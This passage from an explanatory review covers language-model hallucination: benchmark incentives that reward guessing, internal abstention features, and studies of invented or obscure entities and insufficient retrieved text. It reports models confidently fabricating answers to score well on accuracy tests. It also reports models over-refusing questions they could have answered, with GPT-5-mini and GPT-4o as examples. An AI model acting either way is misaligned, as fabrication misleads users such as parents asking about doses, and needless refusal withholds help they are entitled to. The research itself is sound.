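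The weak point in the paper is its assumption that developers choose data and methods to raise their scores on these tests, and that this spreads guessing through training. The assumption is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by training one model under two grading rules and comparing the results. It shows that guessing would raise test scores, but not that the tests cause the guessing in today's chatbots.

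Search does not remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, as may happen in a data void, a guess still scores at least as well as declining to answer.

### Telling the model the rule

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some national exams do it. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state its penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. They want the well-known tests to adopt it, because developers pay little attention to separate tests for hallucination. A model can then guess when a wrong answer does no harm and abstain when the penalty is high, and testers can check whether it does both.

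They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time, comparing each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell gives the average score per question without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
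|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

In the first column, the safeguard lowers every model's accuracy because it discards some right answers while preventing many wrong ones. A developer who cares about accuracy would therefore leave it out. When the rule is stated, the safeguard raises every score.

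This result is a little less impressive than it looks, because the third column tests a different procedure from the first. Where the stated rule had no penalty, abstaining made no sense, so the researchers changed the safeguard to have the model pick the better of its two answers. The second column also shows that a penalty is enough to make the safeguard worthwhile, even if the model isn't told about it.

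Stating the rule helped even without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The models almost always abstained more as the stated threshold went up, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard.

Real users rarely state a penalty, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A parent who asks about Ulvexa won't add that a wrong dose is far worse than no answer, so the model would have to infer that. High scores with open rubrics would show that a model can adjust its caution when told to, but not that it estimates the stakes accurately when nobody mentions them.

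### Inside the model

A model can decline to answer at the right times only if something inside it distinguishes familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal using sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into many simpler components, often called features. They found some features that respond to athletes or films the model can recall facts about, and others that respond to names it has no facts to recall about. Depending on which of these features they artificially strengthened, the model declined to answer questions about well-known names or made up details about unknown ones.

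The tools had found these features in the base model, before chat training, yet the features also controlled when the chatbot abstained. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training repurposed an existing signal. This fits the first step of the argument. Pretraining doesn't teach a model to abstain, but it leaves a rough measure of familiarity that later training can use.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, declining to answer seems to be the default. Features that represent being unable to answer activate for any question in a chat, and features for familiar names switch them off. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". Asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologises and replies that it can't tell. Artificially activating the features for known answers makes the model give Batkin a sport, such as chess, seemingly at random.

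The same mechanism can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that other people wrote. Its features for familiar names were weakly active, which was apparently enough to stop it from declining to answer, as it does by default, even though it had no paper of his to name. If other models work similarly, asking about a completely strange name such as Ulvexa may be safer than asking about an obscure product from a famous brand, because a model can recognise the brand without knowing about the product.

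This account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is incomplete. Changing its answers required interventions much stronger than its features' natural activity, and activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make it decline to answer about Jordan.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different balance in ten smaller open models, measured just before a model writes its first word. It takes the model's internal score for the most likely first word of an answer and subtracts the score for the most likely first word of an abstention. A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the difference matched what the models went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

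The difference was usually smaller for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models did respond to the missing information. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of the components they examined. A model processes its input in a series of layers. Components that favour answering tend to act in the earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act in the later ones, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Moderately strengthening the components that favour abstaining cut wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Yet removing the components that favour answering turned many more abstentions into answers than answers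 into abstentions. Those components therefore seem to help distinguish questions the model should answer from those it should not, as well as pushing it towards an answer.

The models contained more information than they used. When researchers trained a small separate program to read these components and decide whether to answer, it was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than the models' own tendency to answer or abstain. Wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, so decisions about when to abstain can improve without more abstentions.

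These experiments used questions that nobody can answer and questions whose supporting text was missing. They did not cover wrong answers to questions that have an answer, such as when Kalai's birthday is. That omission and differences in training are two possible reasons why the results differ from those for Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which abstaining is the default and familiarity overrides it. Neither line of work shows that accuracy tests caused the bias towards answering.

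### Whether invention is inevitable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* proves that a model that faithfully reproduces the statistics of its training text will invent arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala warn against taking the title to mean that confabulation is unavoidable. A model that doesn't invent facts has to depart from those statistics, however. OpenAI gives the example of a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which says "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes anything up, but it isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense because it doesn't imitate the range of real text.

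The work on familiarity suggests how a real chatbot can abstain instead of inventing an answer. A model can't work out the birthday of a person it has never read about, but it can detect that the person is unfamiliar, and that is enough for it to abstain. Some questions will inevitably stay unanswered. OpenAI notes that accuracy will never reach 100%, even with search and better reasoning, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

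### Differences between laboratories

Accuracy tests alone don't seem to explain how often models guess, because laboratories that face the same tests produce models that guess at very different rates. Calculated from the SimpleQA scores without a stated rule, the share of questions each model left unanswered was roughly 1% for Gemini 3 Pro, 4% for Grok 4, 7% for GPT-5 and 33% for Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not intend a controlled comparison, but settings alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The gap between OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini is even wider.

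Each company's own targets might explain these differences. Public leaderboards can't, though they may explain why guessing is common. Google used SimpleQA accuracy as a headline figure for Gemini 3, whereas Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. This fits the argument about incentives, but two examples are weak evidence, and testing it properly would require knowing what each company rewarded during training.

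Caution also lowered accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of questions correctly by default and 46% when instructed that only right answers counted. By default, it withheld about nine right answers per hundred questions, along with a larger number of wrong ones.

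## How often models invent answers about obscure or non-existent things

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test that is harder than SimpleQA and subtracts points for wrong answers. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote them from official documentation and other recognised sources, and an automated process removed questions that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models.

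One question asks for the heating value of a kind of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted. The models can't search, and they are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the percentages of questions that a model answers correctly, partially, incorrectly and not at all. The test's two main scores are

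net score = *c* − *i*

hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so a rate of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of what the model writes is false.

### From 2025 to 2026

Only three of the 36 models in the first round had a net score above zero, which is what a model would score by declining every question. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 81%, meaning it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, or about 49% of the total. Claude 4.1 Opus gave slightly fewer correct answers but also fewer wrong ones, and it came first with a net score of 4.8.

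Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It was 14 points more accurate than the previous best model, but it still nearly always guessed when it lacked the answer.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a 3,000-question version that leaves out old questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, most models score lower on the new version for this reason. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model from September 2026, has results on both versions. The table gives percentages of all questions, except in the last two columns. Some figures are calculated from the published scores, and rounding affects the totals.

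| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 53 | 41 | 6 | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2025 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
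| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

On the new set, Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it answered 68 − 46 = 22% wrongly. That is about 69% of the 32% it did not get right.

On the 2025 questions, Fable 5.1 and Claude 4.5 Haiku gave wrong answers about equally often, 24 and 22 times per hundred questions, but their hallucination rates were 73% and 26%. Haiku answered few questions correctly and usually declined to answer the rest. Fable 5.1 answered four times as many correctly, which left far fewer questions it could decline, and it gave wrong answers to most of those. A model that answered every question correctly except one, and gave a wrong answer to that one, would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

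The figure that matters depends on what the user is asking. When Fable 5.1 gives a definite answer to one of these difficult questions, there is roughly a one in four chance that it is wrong (22 out of 90, ignoring partial answers). For GPT-5 the chance is more than one in two. But in a data void the model can't have learned the answer, because nobody has published it. The hallucination rate is then the better guide, because it shows how the model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. Fable 5.1's rate of 69% is not much better than GPT-5's 81%. Fable 5.1 knows far more than Claude 4.1 Opus did, but it is less cautious.

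Google's models changed in the other direction. Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to about 41% of the questions. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on about 5% of a set that left out the easy questions. It answered about 59% correctly, so it did not reduce its errors simply by declining everything. The difference between these two models is larger than most differences between laboratories, which suggests that developers have a good deal of control over how often their models guess.

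Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on the new set, 4%. Whatever its accuracy, it can't have given wrong answers to more than about 4% of the questions. Its net score is not among the top three, so it is at most 46. With so few wrong answers, Argon can have answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly, and it must have left at least about half unanswered or only partly answered. A model can also get a low rate by hardly answering at all. For the older questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model too small to have memorised many specialist facts.

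### When extra guesses pay

Anthropic's recent models have tended to answer more questions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, 14 points above its predecessor's, because it answered more often when uncertain. Its net score still rose by 7 points.

Fable 5.1 had the same net score as the earlier Fable 5, because right and wrong answers both rose by about 1.8 percentage points as shares of all questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the older questions and got 67.2% right, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%.

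That is the break-even point when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. If a wrong answer lost three points, as in the stricter rule that Kalai and colleagues considered, the same change would have lowered the score. In a pub quiz that doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, the extra guesses would have raised it.

Artificial Analysis also uses this test in its overall ranking of models, so an influential leaderboard now rewards abstention to some extent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With these weights, a model can lose points by learning a fact. Suppose that Fable 5.1 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it used to decline. Its accuracy would rise from 68% to 69%. But out of every 100 questions, it would still answer 22 wrongly,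 while the number it didn't answer correctly would fall from 32 to 31, so its hallucination rate would rise. Its contribution to the ranking would fall from 8.36 points to 8.35. The loss is trivial, but a model should not lose anything by learning a fact, and under the net score it wouldn't.

Each of these questions has a published answer, so none is a data void. Jackson and colleagues selected them to be difficult for leading models, so the percentages would be much lower for the questions people ordinarily ask. Some of the wrong answers are also not inventions. The grading instructions count "1.5" as incorrect when the software version is "1.5.0", and a model may have learned a false figure from an inaccurate web page, which the test can't distinguish from making one up.

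### Things that do not exist

A test with invented subjects avoids some of these problems because any specific claim about a thing that doesn't exist is false, so none can be almost right. But it is hard to make up thousands of plausible things and be sure that none of them is real. Jung and Gonen (2026) automated this in *PHANTOMBENCH* and produced 62,411 concepts in June 2026.

The invented technical terms were made by cutting real words into pieces and joining the pieces, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" gave "entermolecule". These new words then replaced about half of the words in a real term, which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". The invented names of events, places and creative works combined a common pattern, such as "Battle for", with a rarer word or phrase from the same category, such as "Wagner".

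To check that the invented terms and names were new, the researchers searched for each one, capitalised four ways, in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers and code. They discarded any that appeared. Two people then compared samples with real but rare concepts and rated the invented terms as plausible and as specific as the real ones. They rated the invented names as plausible too, but these tended to be vaguer.

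This check can't prove that something doesn't exist, because a word may have been coined after Dolma ends in 2023 or appear only in places that Dolma doesn't cover. Some of the concepts also carry more meaning than Ulvexa. "Levamisole dermatitis" is supposed to be invented, but levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis a real condition, so a doctor could make sense of the phrase. Counting replies that only guess at a phrase's meaning from its parts as abstentions reduces this problem. The items most similar to Ulvexa are 302 made-up medical names, such as "Clutterine" and "Airsicol".

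PhantomBench asked about each concept in several ways. Some questions left its existence open ("Does the term 'X' actually exist?"), while others took it for granted ("What does 'X' mean?"). A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged whether each reply was an abstention. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that were not judged to be abstentions. It can't be compared with the rate in AA-Omniscience, which is defined quite differently.

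Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, but only six, all small and open, on the full set. On average, these six gave an invented answer 33.4% of the time when asked what something means, and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it exists. Rates varied widely between models, so these averages are a poor guide to any one of them. Averaged over the questions, Gemma 3 12B invented answers 73.3% of the time, Mistral 7B 33.9%, Qwen 2.5 7B 9.1% and Llama 3.1 8B 7.3%.

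The wording of the question had its largest effect on models that reason before they answer. On a subset of about 1,000 terms, GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, accepted that an invented term existed only 4% of the time at its low reasoning setting. But when asked where the thing was discovered or took place, it gave an answer 73% of the time, which fell to 44% with more reasoning. The model could evidently detect that something was wrong with the term, but this mostly didn't affect its answers unless the question was about existence.

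So a parent who asks "How much Ulvexa can a child take?" is at greater risk than one who first asks whether Ulvexa exists. Asking first doesn't always help, though. With invented names, Gemini 2.5 Pro went wrong about 29% of the time whether the question was about existence or meaning. With invented terms, Llama 3.1 8B did worse when asked about existence, wrongly confirming that the terms existed 14% of the time but inventing a date for them only 1% of the time.

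Larger models did not reliably do better. When asked what an invented term meant, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) made up a meaning 51% of the time, compared with 26% for the version with 8 billion. Qwen 3 improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, then got worse at 32 billion. Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, made up meanings for 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for Gemma 3. But a medical version of Mistral did so more often than the original, 76% compared with 67%, and a legal version raised the rate on legal terms from 64% to 90%. A plausible reason is that training on medical or legal text makes the field's vocabulary familiar without teaching the model which terms are real, although the experiment doesn't test this.

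The newest models in PhantomBench date from 2025, so its percentages are out of date for leading chatbots. Its findings that wording matters and that larger models do no better are more likely to last, because they depend less on how much a model knows.

Even a reply that counts as an abstention can contain false claims. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 such replies and found that 23 also made specific claims about related subjects. In 11 of those 23, some of the claims were false. For example, a chatbot might say that it doesn't recognise Ulvexa and then add a false statement about a similar supplement, and the reply would still count as a successful abstention.

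### Rare things

Jung and Gonen cite several studies from 2023 and 2024 that found language models are less accurate on obscure subjects. One of these studies introduced PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. The rarer a subject is in the training text, the more likely a model is to make something up about it, which is roughly what the singleton theorem would predict.

The pattern also appears in programming. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, asked models for code in four languages and checked whether the packages and functions in it exist. GPT-5 invented at least one package or function in 29% of its replies about Python, a very widely used language, and in 62% of those about Elixir, a much less common one. The gap was small for Claude Opus 4.5, at 20% for Python and 23% for Elixir.

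In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues tested whether models invent answers more often about things that don't exist than about obscure real ones. They used 350 short questions, including some about artworks and research papers. Half of the artworks and papers were real but little known, such as a painting by an artist who exhibits in local galleries or a paper with fewer than 50 citations. The other half were made up. The questions about both followed the same templates, such as asking for an artwork's dimensions or who wrote a paper.

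The models were more likely to abstain on made-up items, such as a painting that doesn't exist, and more likely to give false answers about real ones that few people have written about. Fan and colleagues suggest that a rare title leaves some consistent trace in the training text, enough for the model to attempt an answer, whereas an invented title leaves none. Similarly, a half-familiar name can stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from abstaining.

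Part of the gap may come from how the invented names sound. The made-up items have titles like "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", and one of the places is called Mount Everbriar. These sound like names from fantasy novels, and a model may respond to that style rather than to the name being unfamiliar. If so, models would be less likely to detect a plainer name invented by a seller.

The PhantomBench findings are compatible with the gap in HalluHard, although they at first seem to contradict it. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates on invented, rare and common concepts across 64 combinations of model, question and data set. The rates for invented concepts correlated strongly with those for rare ones (0.755) and only weakly with those for common ones (0.322), so they conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones in testing. But the correlation only means that the models and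 questions with more abstentions on invented concepts also tend to have more on rare ones. The two rates could still differ by a constant amount. The invented concepts in PhantomBench also consist largely of real words, so they may leave the kind of faint trace that Fan and colleagues associate with rare items.

Most data voids concern real things, such as Harrold-Oklaunion or a small firm's supplement with three reviews and a page in a trade directory. If Fan and colleagues are right, tests with invented names make chatbots seem better at handling such thin coverage than they are.

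Reasoning before answering affected models differently in this experiment. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often, especially on rare items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less often.

### Longer answers

Short questions make it easy for a model to abstain. Most of HalluHard is closer to ordinary use, with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each followed by two more from a language model playing the user. The model being tested is told to cite a source for every factual claim. A checking system then looks up the source and reads it to see whether it supports the claim.

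Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 failed this check on 84% of its claims about research questions, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning failed on 75%. A claim fails if its source doesn't fully support it, even if the claim is true, so these figures don't measure how many claims were false. The researchers also chose half of the papers behind the questions because they were little known. When checkers assessed references and content separately, they found a faulty reference in 39% of Opus 4.5's claims and a mismatch between the claim and its source in 84%. A reader who checks only that the source exists would therefore miss most of these failures. A paper's title appears in many places, while its details usually appear only in the paper, so a model can more easily name a real paper than state its contents correctly.

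Models also repeated some of their errors. Depending on the model, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in its first answer about a research question reappeared later in the conversation. A model's input includes its own earlier replies, and nothing marks them as unreliable. If a chatbot invents an ingredient of Ulvexa in its first reply, a parent who then asks about side effects may get an answer about that ingredient.

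### The cost of caution

A model can avoid all of these errors by declining to answer, but then it is useless. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, measured how often 25 models did this. (This is not the Robertson who studied Google's warning banners.) They drew random subjects from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked for an overview of about 200 words that had to include three particular details. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, his birthplace and his children. They did this 150 times in each of ten rounds.

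GPT-OSS-20B declined to answer 55.9% of the questions, GPT-5-mini 49.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 49.4%, while GPT-4.1 declined only 0.3%. The full GPT-5, which had the best overall score, fell between them at 10.1%.

Declining to answer more often sometimes reduces a model's errors with almost no loss of correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each wrote an overview that matched the subject 38.8% of the time, which suggests that they had similar knowledge. But Llama declined 31% of the questions and Gemma declined under 3%, so Llama described the wrong thing 30% of the time, compared with 59% for Gemma.

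For OpenAI's small models the trade-off was much worse. GPT-4.1-mini answered nearly every question, and per hundred questions it matched the subject about 78 times and missed it about 22 times. Its successor, GPT-5-mini, matched it about 46 times, missed it 4 times and declined 50 times, which is about 18 fewer misses but about 32 fewer matches. The two models may differ in knowledge as well as in how readily they decline, but they have the same training cut-off date, and such a large loss of knowledge seems unlikely. GPT-5-mini probably declined many questions it could have answered.

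These counts are rough because the automatic filter that decided whether an overview matched its subject agreed with human judges only 79% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish 4 from 22, but not to rank models a few points apart. The overall score also gives substantial credit for abstaining, since declining earns one of the three available points. A model that declined everything would score about 33%, higher than six of the 25 models. AA-Omniscience had a similar problem in its first round, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for wrong answers.

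In PhantomBench, the models that abstained most on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on common ones. Part of their good result therefore came from a general reluctance to answer rather than from recognising that a concept was invented.

When a model unnecessarily declines to answer a question about a well-documented medicine, the user can't tell this apart from a data void. Robertson and colleagues recommend that a model that declines should also explain how to find reliable information. This makes up for most of the harm in the case of the medicine, but for Ulvexa the obvious advice is to look up the name, and that search would lead the parent to the seller's page.

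## When search results do not contain the answer

Web search reduces confabulation on well-covered topics because the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. For example, a chatbot that never learned a senator's birthday can find it in a biography. On thinly covered topics, a search engine still returns pages, but they may use the same words as the question without answering it. The model can then use details from those pages to make an answer sound plausible, even though they give it no more evidence of what the true answer is.

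A search can find nothing relevant, as a search for Ulvexa would have before the seller published anything. It can also find text that is relevant but incomplete. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, give the example of asking which of the two most-watched television finales ran longer. A system might find viewing figures for both but no running times. A search can also return reliable and unreliable text together. Someone asking whether Britain had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, might find both a fact check denying it and fake news clips announcing the ban.

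### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for whether retrieved text is enough to answer a question. A question has sufficient context if the text supports at least one plausible answer, where "plausible" means the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The model may combine facts from the text but may not add missing ones. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't settle where Bob was born. The context would be sufficient if the text also named his mother as Alice and mentioned that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

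Testing whether a text contains enough information to answer a question doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a chatbot can do it before replying. For the same reason, a text with a false answer can pass. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) uses the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A text explaining what the error means is relevant but insufficient, while one that names CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is sufficient. But the story seems to be a legend. Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the web at CERN, has called it a myth.

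The seller's page recommends Ulvexa from the age of three, so it is sufficient context for the parent's question. Sufficiency measures whether an answer is present, and someone still has to judge whether to believe it. Contradictory text counts as insufficient unless it offers a way to choose between the answers. If a pharmacist published a page advising against Ulvexa for all children, the search results could therefore become insufficient, even though the parent would be better informed.

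To automate the test, Joren and colleagues labelled 115 questions and texts by hand and compared several programs with these labels. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched the hand labels 93% of the time. The researchers then used it to label about 1,450 questions from three standard benchmarks. The supplied text was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions from Musique, a benchmark where each answer requires several linked facts.

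The table gives five models' results on the 115 hand-labelled questions, 63 with sufficient text and 52 without. Each cell lists the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

| Model | Sufficient text: right / abstained / wrong | Insufficient text: right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84 / 2 / 14 | 10 / 50 / 40 |
| GPT-4o | 83 / 5 / 13 | 23 / 62 / 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 / 11 / 3 | 10 / 54 / 37 |
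| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78 / 5 / 18 | 8 / 73 / 19 |
| Gemma 27B | 71 / 3 / 25 | 10 / 56 / 35 |

When the text was insufficient, every model abstained at least half the time, but the answers the models did give were usually wrong. About four in five of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were false, compared with about one in seven when the text was sufficient. GPT-4o had the lowest share of false answers without sufficient text, at two in five. A single question changes the figures in the right-hand column by about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

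The leading models did much better on the three larger tests, where they correctly answered 35–62% of the questions that came without sufficient text. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In other cases the model already knew the answer, or the text supplied one fact it needed and the model knew the rest. Models get less of this help in a data void, since training can't have supplied the missing facts.

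### Fewer abstentions with documents

Supplying documents also made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while GPT-4o's rate fell only from 34% to 31%. Part of this drop is desirable, because a model that has found the answer should give it, but the extra wrong answers are harmful. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the documents, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those with insufficient documents, which may well be harder.

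Giving a model documents doesn't always increase its errors. With documents, the small model Mistral 7B answered 28.8% of Musique questions correctly, up from 6.6%, while its abstentions fell from 29.8% to 11.8% and its wrong answers from 63.6% to 59.4%. Even without documents, it had guessed at most questions instead of abstaining, so few abstentions could turn into wrong answers.

Joren and colleagues suspect that the presence of any text makes a model more confident. If several pages that mention an unknown product make its name seem familiar, their explanation would fit the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default until it recognises a name. Nobody has tested that link in this setting. Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, also found that longer retrieved texts bring in more irrelevant material, which makes a model's answers worse.

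Chatbots in ordinary use may show a similar trade-off. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that they repeated false claims in NewsGuard's tests twice as often as a year earlier. During that year, developers made them decline fewer questions and gave them access to the web. Both changes also made the chatbots more accurate on some questions, and we can't tell from the doubling alone how much each change contributed to it.

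Joren and colleagues tested only models from 2024, so their percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. Gemini 4 Carbon, for instance, guesses far less than earlier Google models when it answers without documents, and it may also be more careful when it has them.

### Selective answering

The simplest remedy would be to abstain whenever the text is insufficient, but that would throw away many right answers. Joren and colleagues instead combine two signals. One is the model's own estimate of the chance that its answer is right, *c*. The other is a sufficiency label, *s*, which is 1 if a second, smaller model judges the text sufficient and 0 if not. A formula turns these into a score:

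score = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β*c* + γ*s*))

The researchers fit the weights α, β and γ to questions with known answers, so that a higher score means a wrong answer is less likely. The system then answers only if the score exceeds a threshold. A medical service could set a high threshold and answer few questions, while a trivia game could set a low one. A fair comparison therefore requires methods to answer the same share of questions.

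Adding the sufficiency label raised the share of given answers that were right by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using the model's confidence alone. The largest gains were for Gemma on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Gemma showed no gain on Musique, where the fitted weight γ was zero. It was right so rarely on Musique that its confidence already predicted most of its errors.

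Training a model to abstain worked less well. The researchers retrained Mistral on 2,000 questions. For 400 of them with insufficient text, they changed the answer to "I don't know." On Musique, the retrained model abstained only 2.2% of the time, less than before the retraining, and its wrong answers rose to 74.8%. Retraining on the ordinary answers alone had eliminated abstentions, so the 400 examples had some effect, but not enough to offset the other 1,600.

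For Ulvexa, selective answering would help most before the seller's page appeared, because the sufficiency label would be 0, which lowers the score. Once the page is online, the label becomes 1 and the method makes the model more likely to repeat what the page says.

### Searching again

In 2026 Google released a system that uses the sufficiency test to decide whether to keep searching. Rashtchian and Juan describe a doctor who asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds the medicines and the diet. A checking program detects that the results don't cover allergies and requests a new search for words such as "rashes", which finds the missing record. Without that step, a chatbot might have left allergies out of its answer, and the doctor might have concluded that the patient had none.

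On 824 questions that need several facts, the system answered 90.1% correctly even when it first had to choose among four collections of documents. Google reports improvements of up to 34% over ordinary retrieval on such tests. However, the collections contained the answers, so a system could find them if it kept searching. In a data void, a system that searches until it finds an answer may stop at the seller's page. The check would have to consider who wrote a page as well as whether it contains an answer.

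### Flawed documents

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested whether models notice when the documents in front of them can't support an answer. They call the right response a refusal, though it is really an abstention. They started with questions that leading models had answered correctly from the original documents, then had language models alter the question or the text in one of six ways:

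- The wording becomes ambiguous.
- The text contradicts itself, for example by giving a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million.
- A necessary fact is missing, such as the name of the chief executive.
- The question assumes something false, such as that the company has a division on Mars.
- The text has the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries for a question about a city's average income.
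- The question asks for an opinion that facts can't settle.

Some alterations were mild enough that the model should still answer. For the rest, it had to abstain and name the right kind of flaw. With a single document, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score on these cases, 73.0%. With several documents, it scored 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%.

These scores understate how often the models abstained, because a model that abstains but gives the wrong reason gets no credit. Models often named missing information when the flaw was something else. A parent who reads "there is not enough information" when the real problem is a contradiction has still avoided a false answer. Missing information was also among the easier flaws to identify, which is encouraging for data voids, while nearly every model failed to identify the wrong level of detail.

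Abstaining more often again meant declining questions that should have been answered. With a single document, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but declined over 60% of those it should have answered. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning improved its score by less than one percentage point. Larger models were not consistently better, but training on pairs of better and worse replies helped, more than tripling the score of one version of OLMo, an open model. That suggests developers can improve this ability through training, although OLMo's scores stayed below 20%.

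The test measures only how models read the text they are given, not how often real searches return flawed text. The flaws in that text are also artificial. A paragraph about revenue that contradicts itself is easier to recognize as flawed than a professional-looking sales page with no contradictions.

### Which source to believe

A model given both good and bad text has to decide how much weight to give each source. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested how models do this using questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in a certain country in 1984. After a model answered, the researchers told it what figure a named news site had given and asked it to answer again. The site's figure was the true value multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites ranged from reliable to unreliable and from popular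 to obscure.

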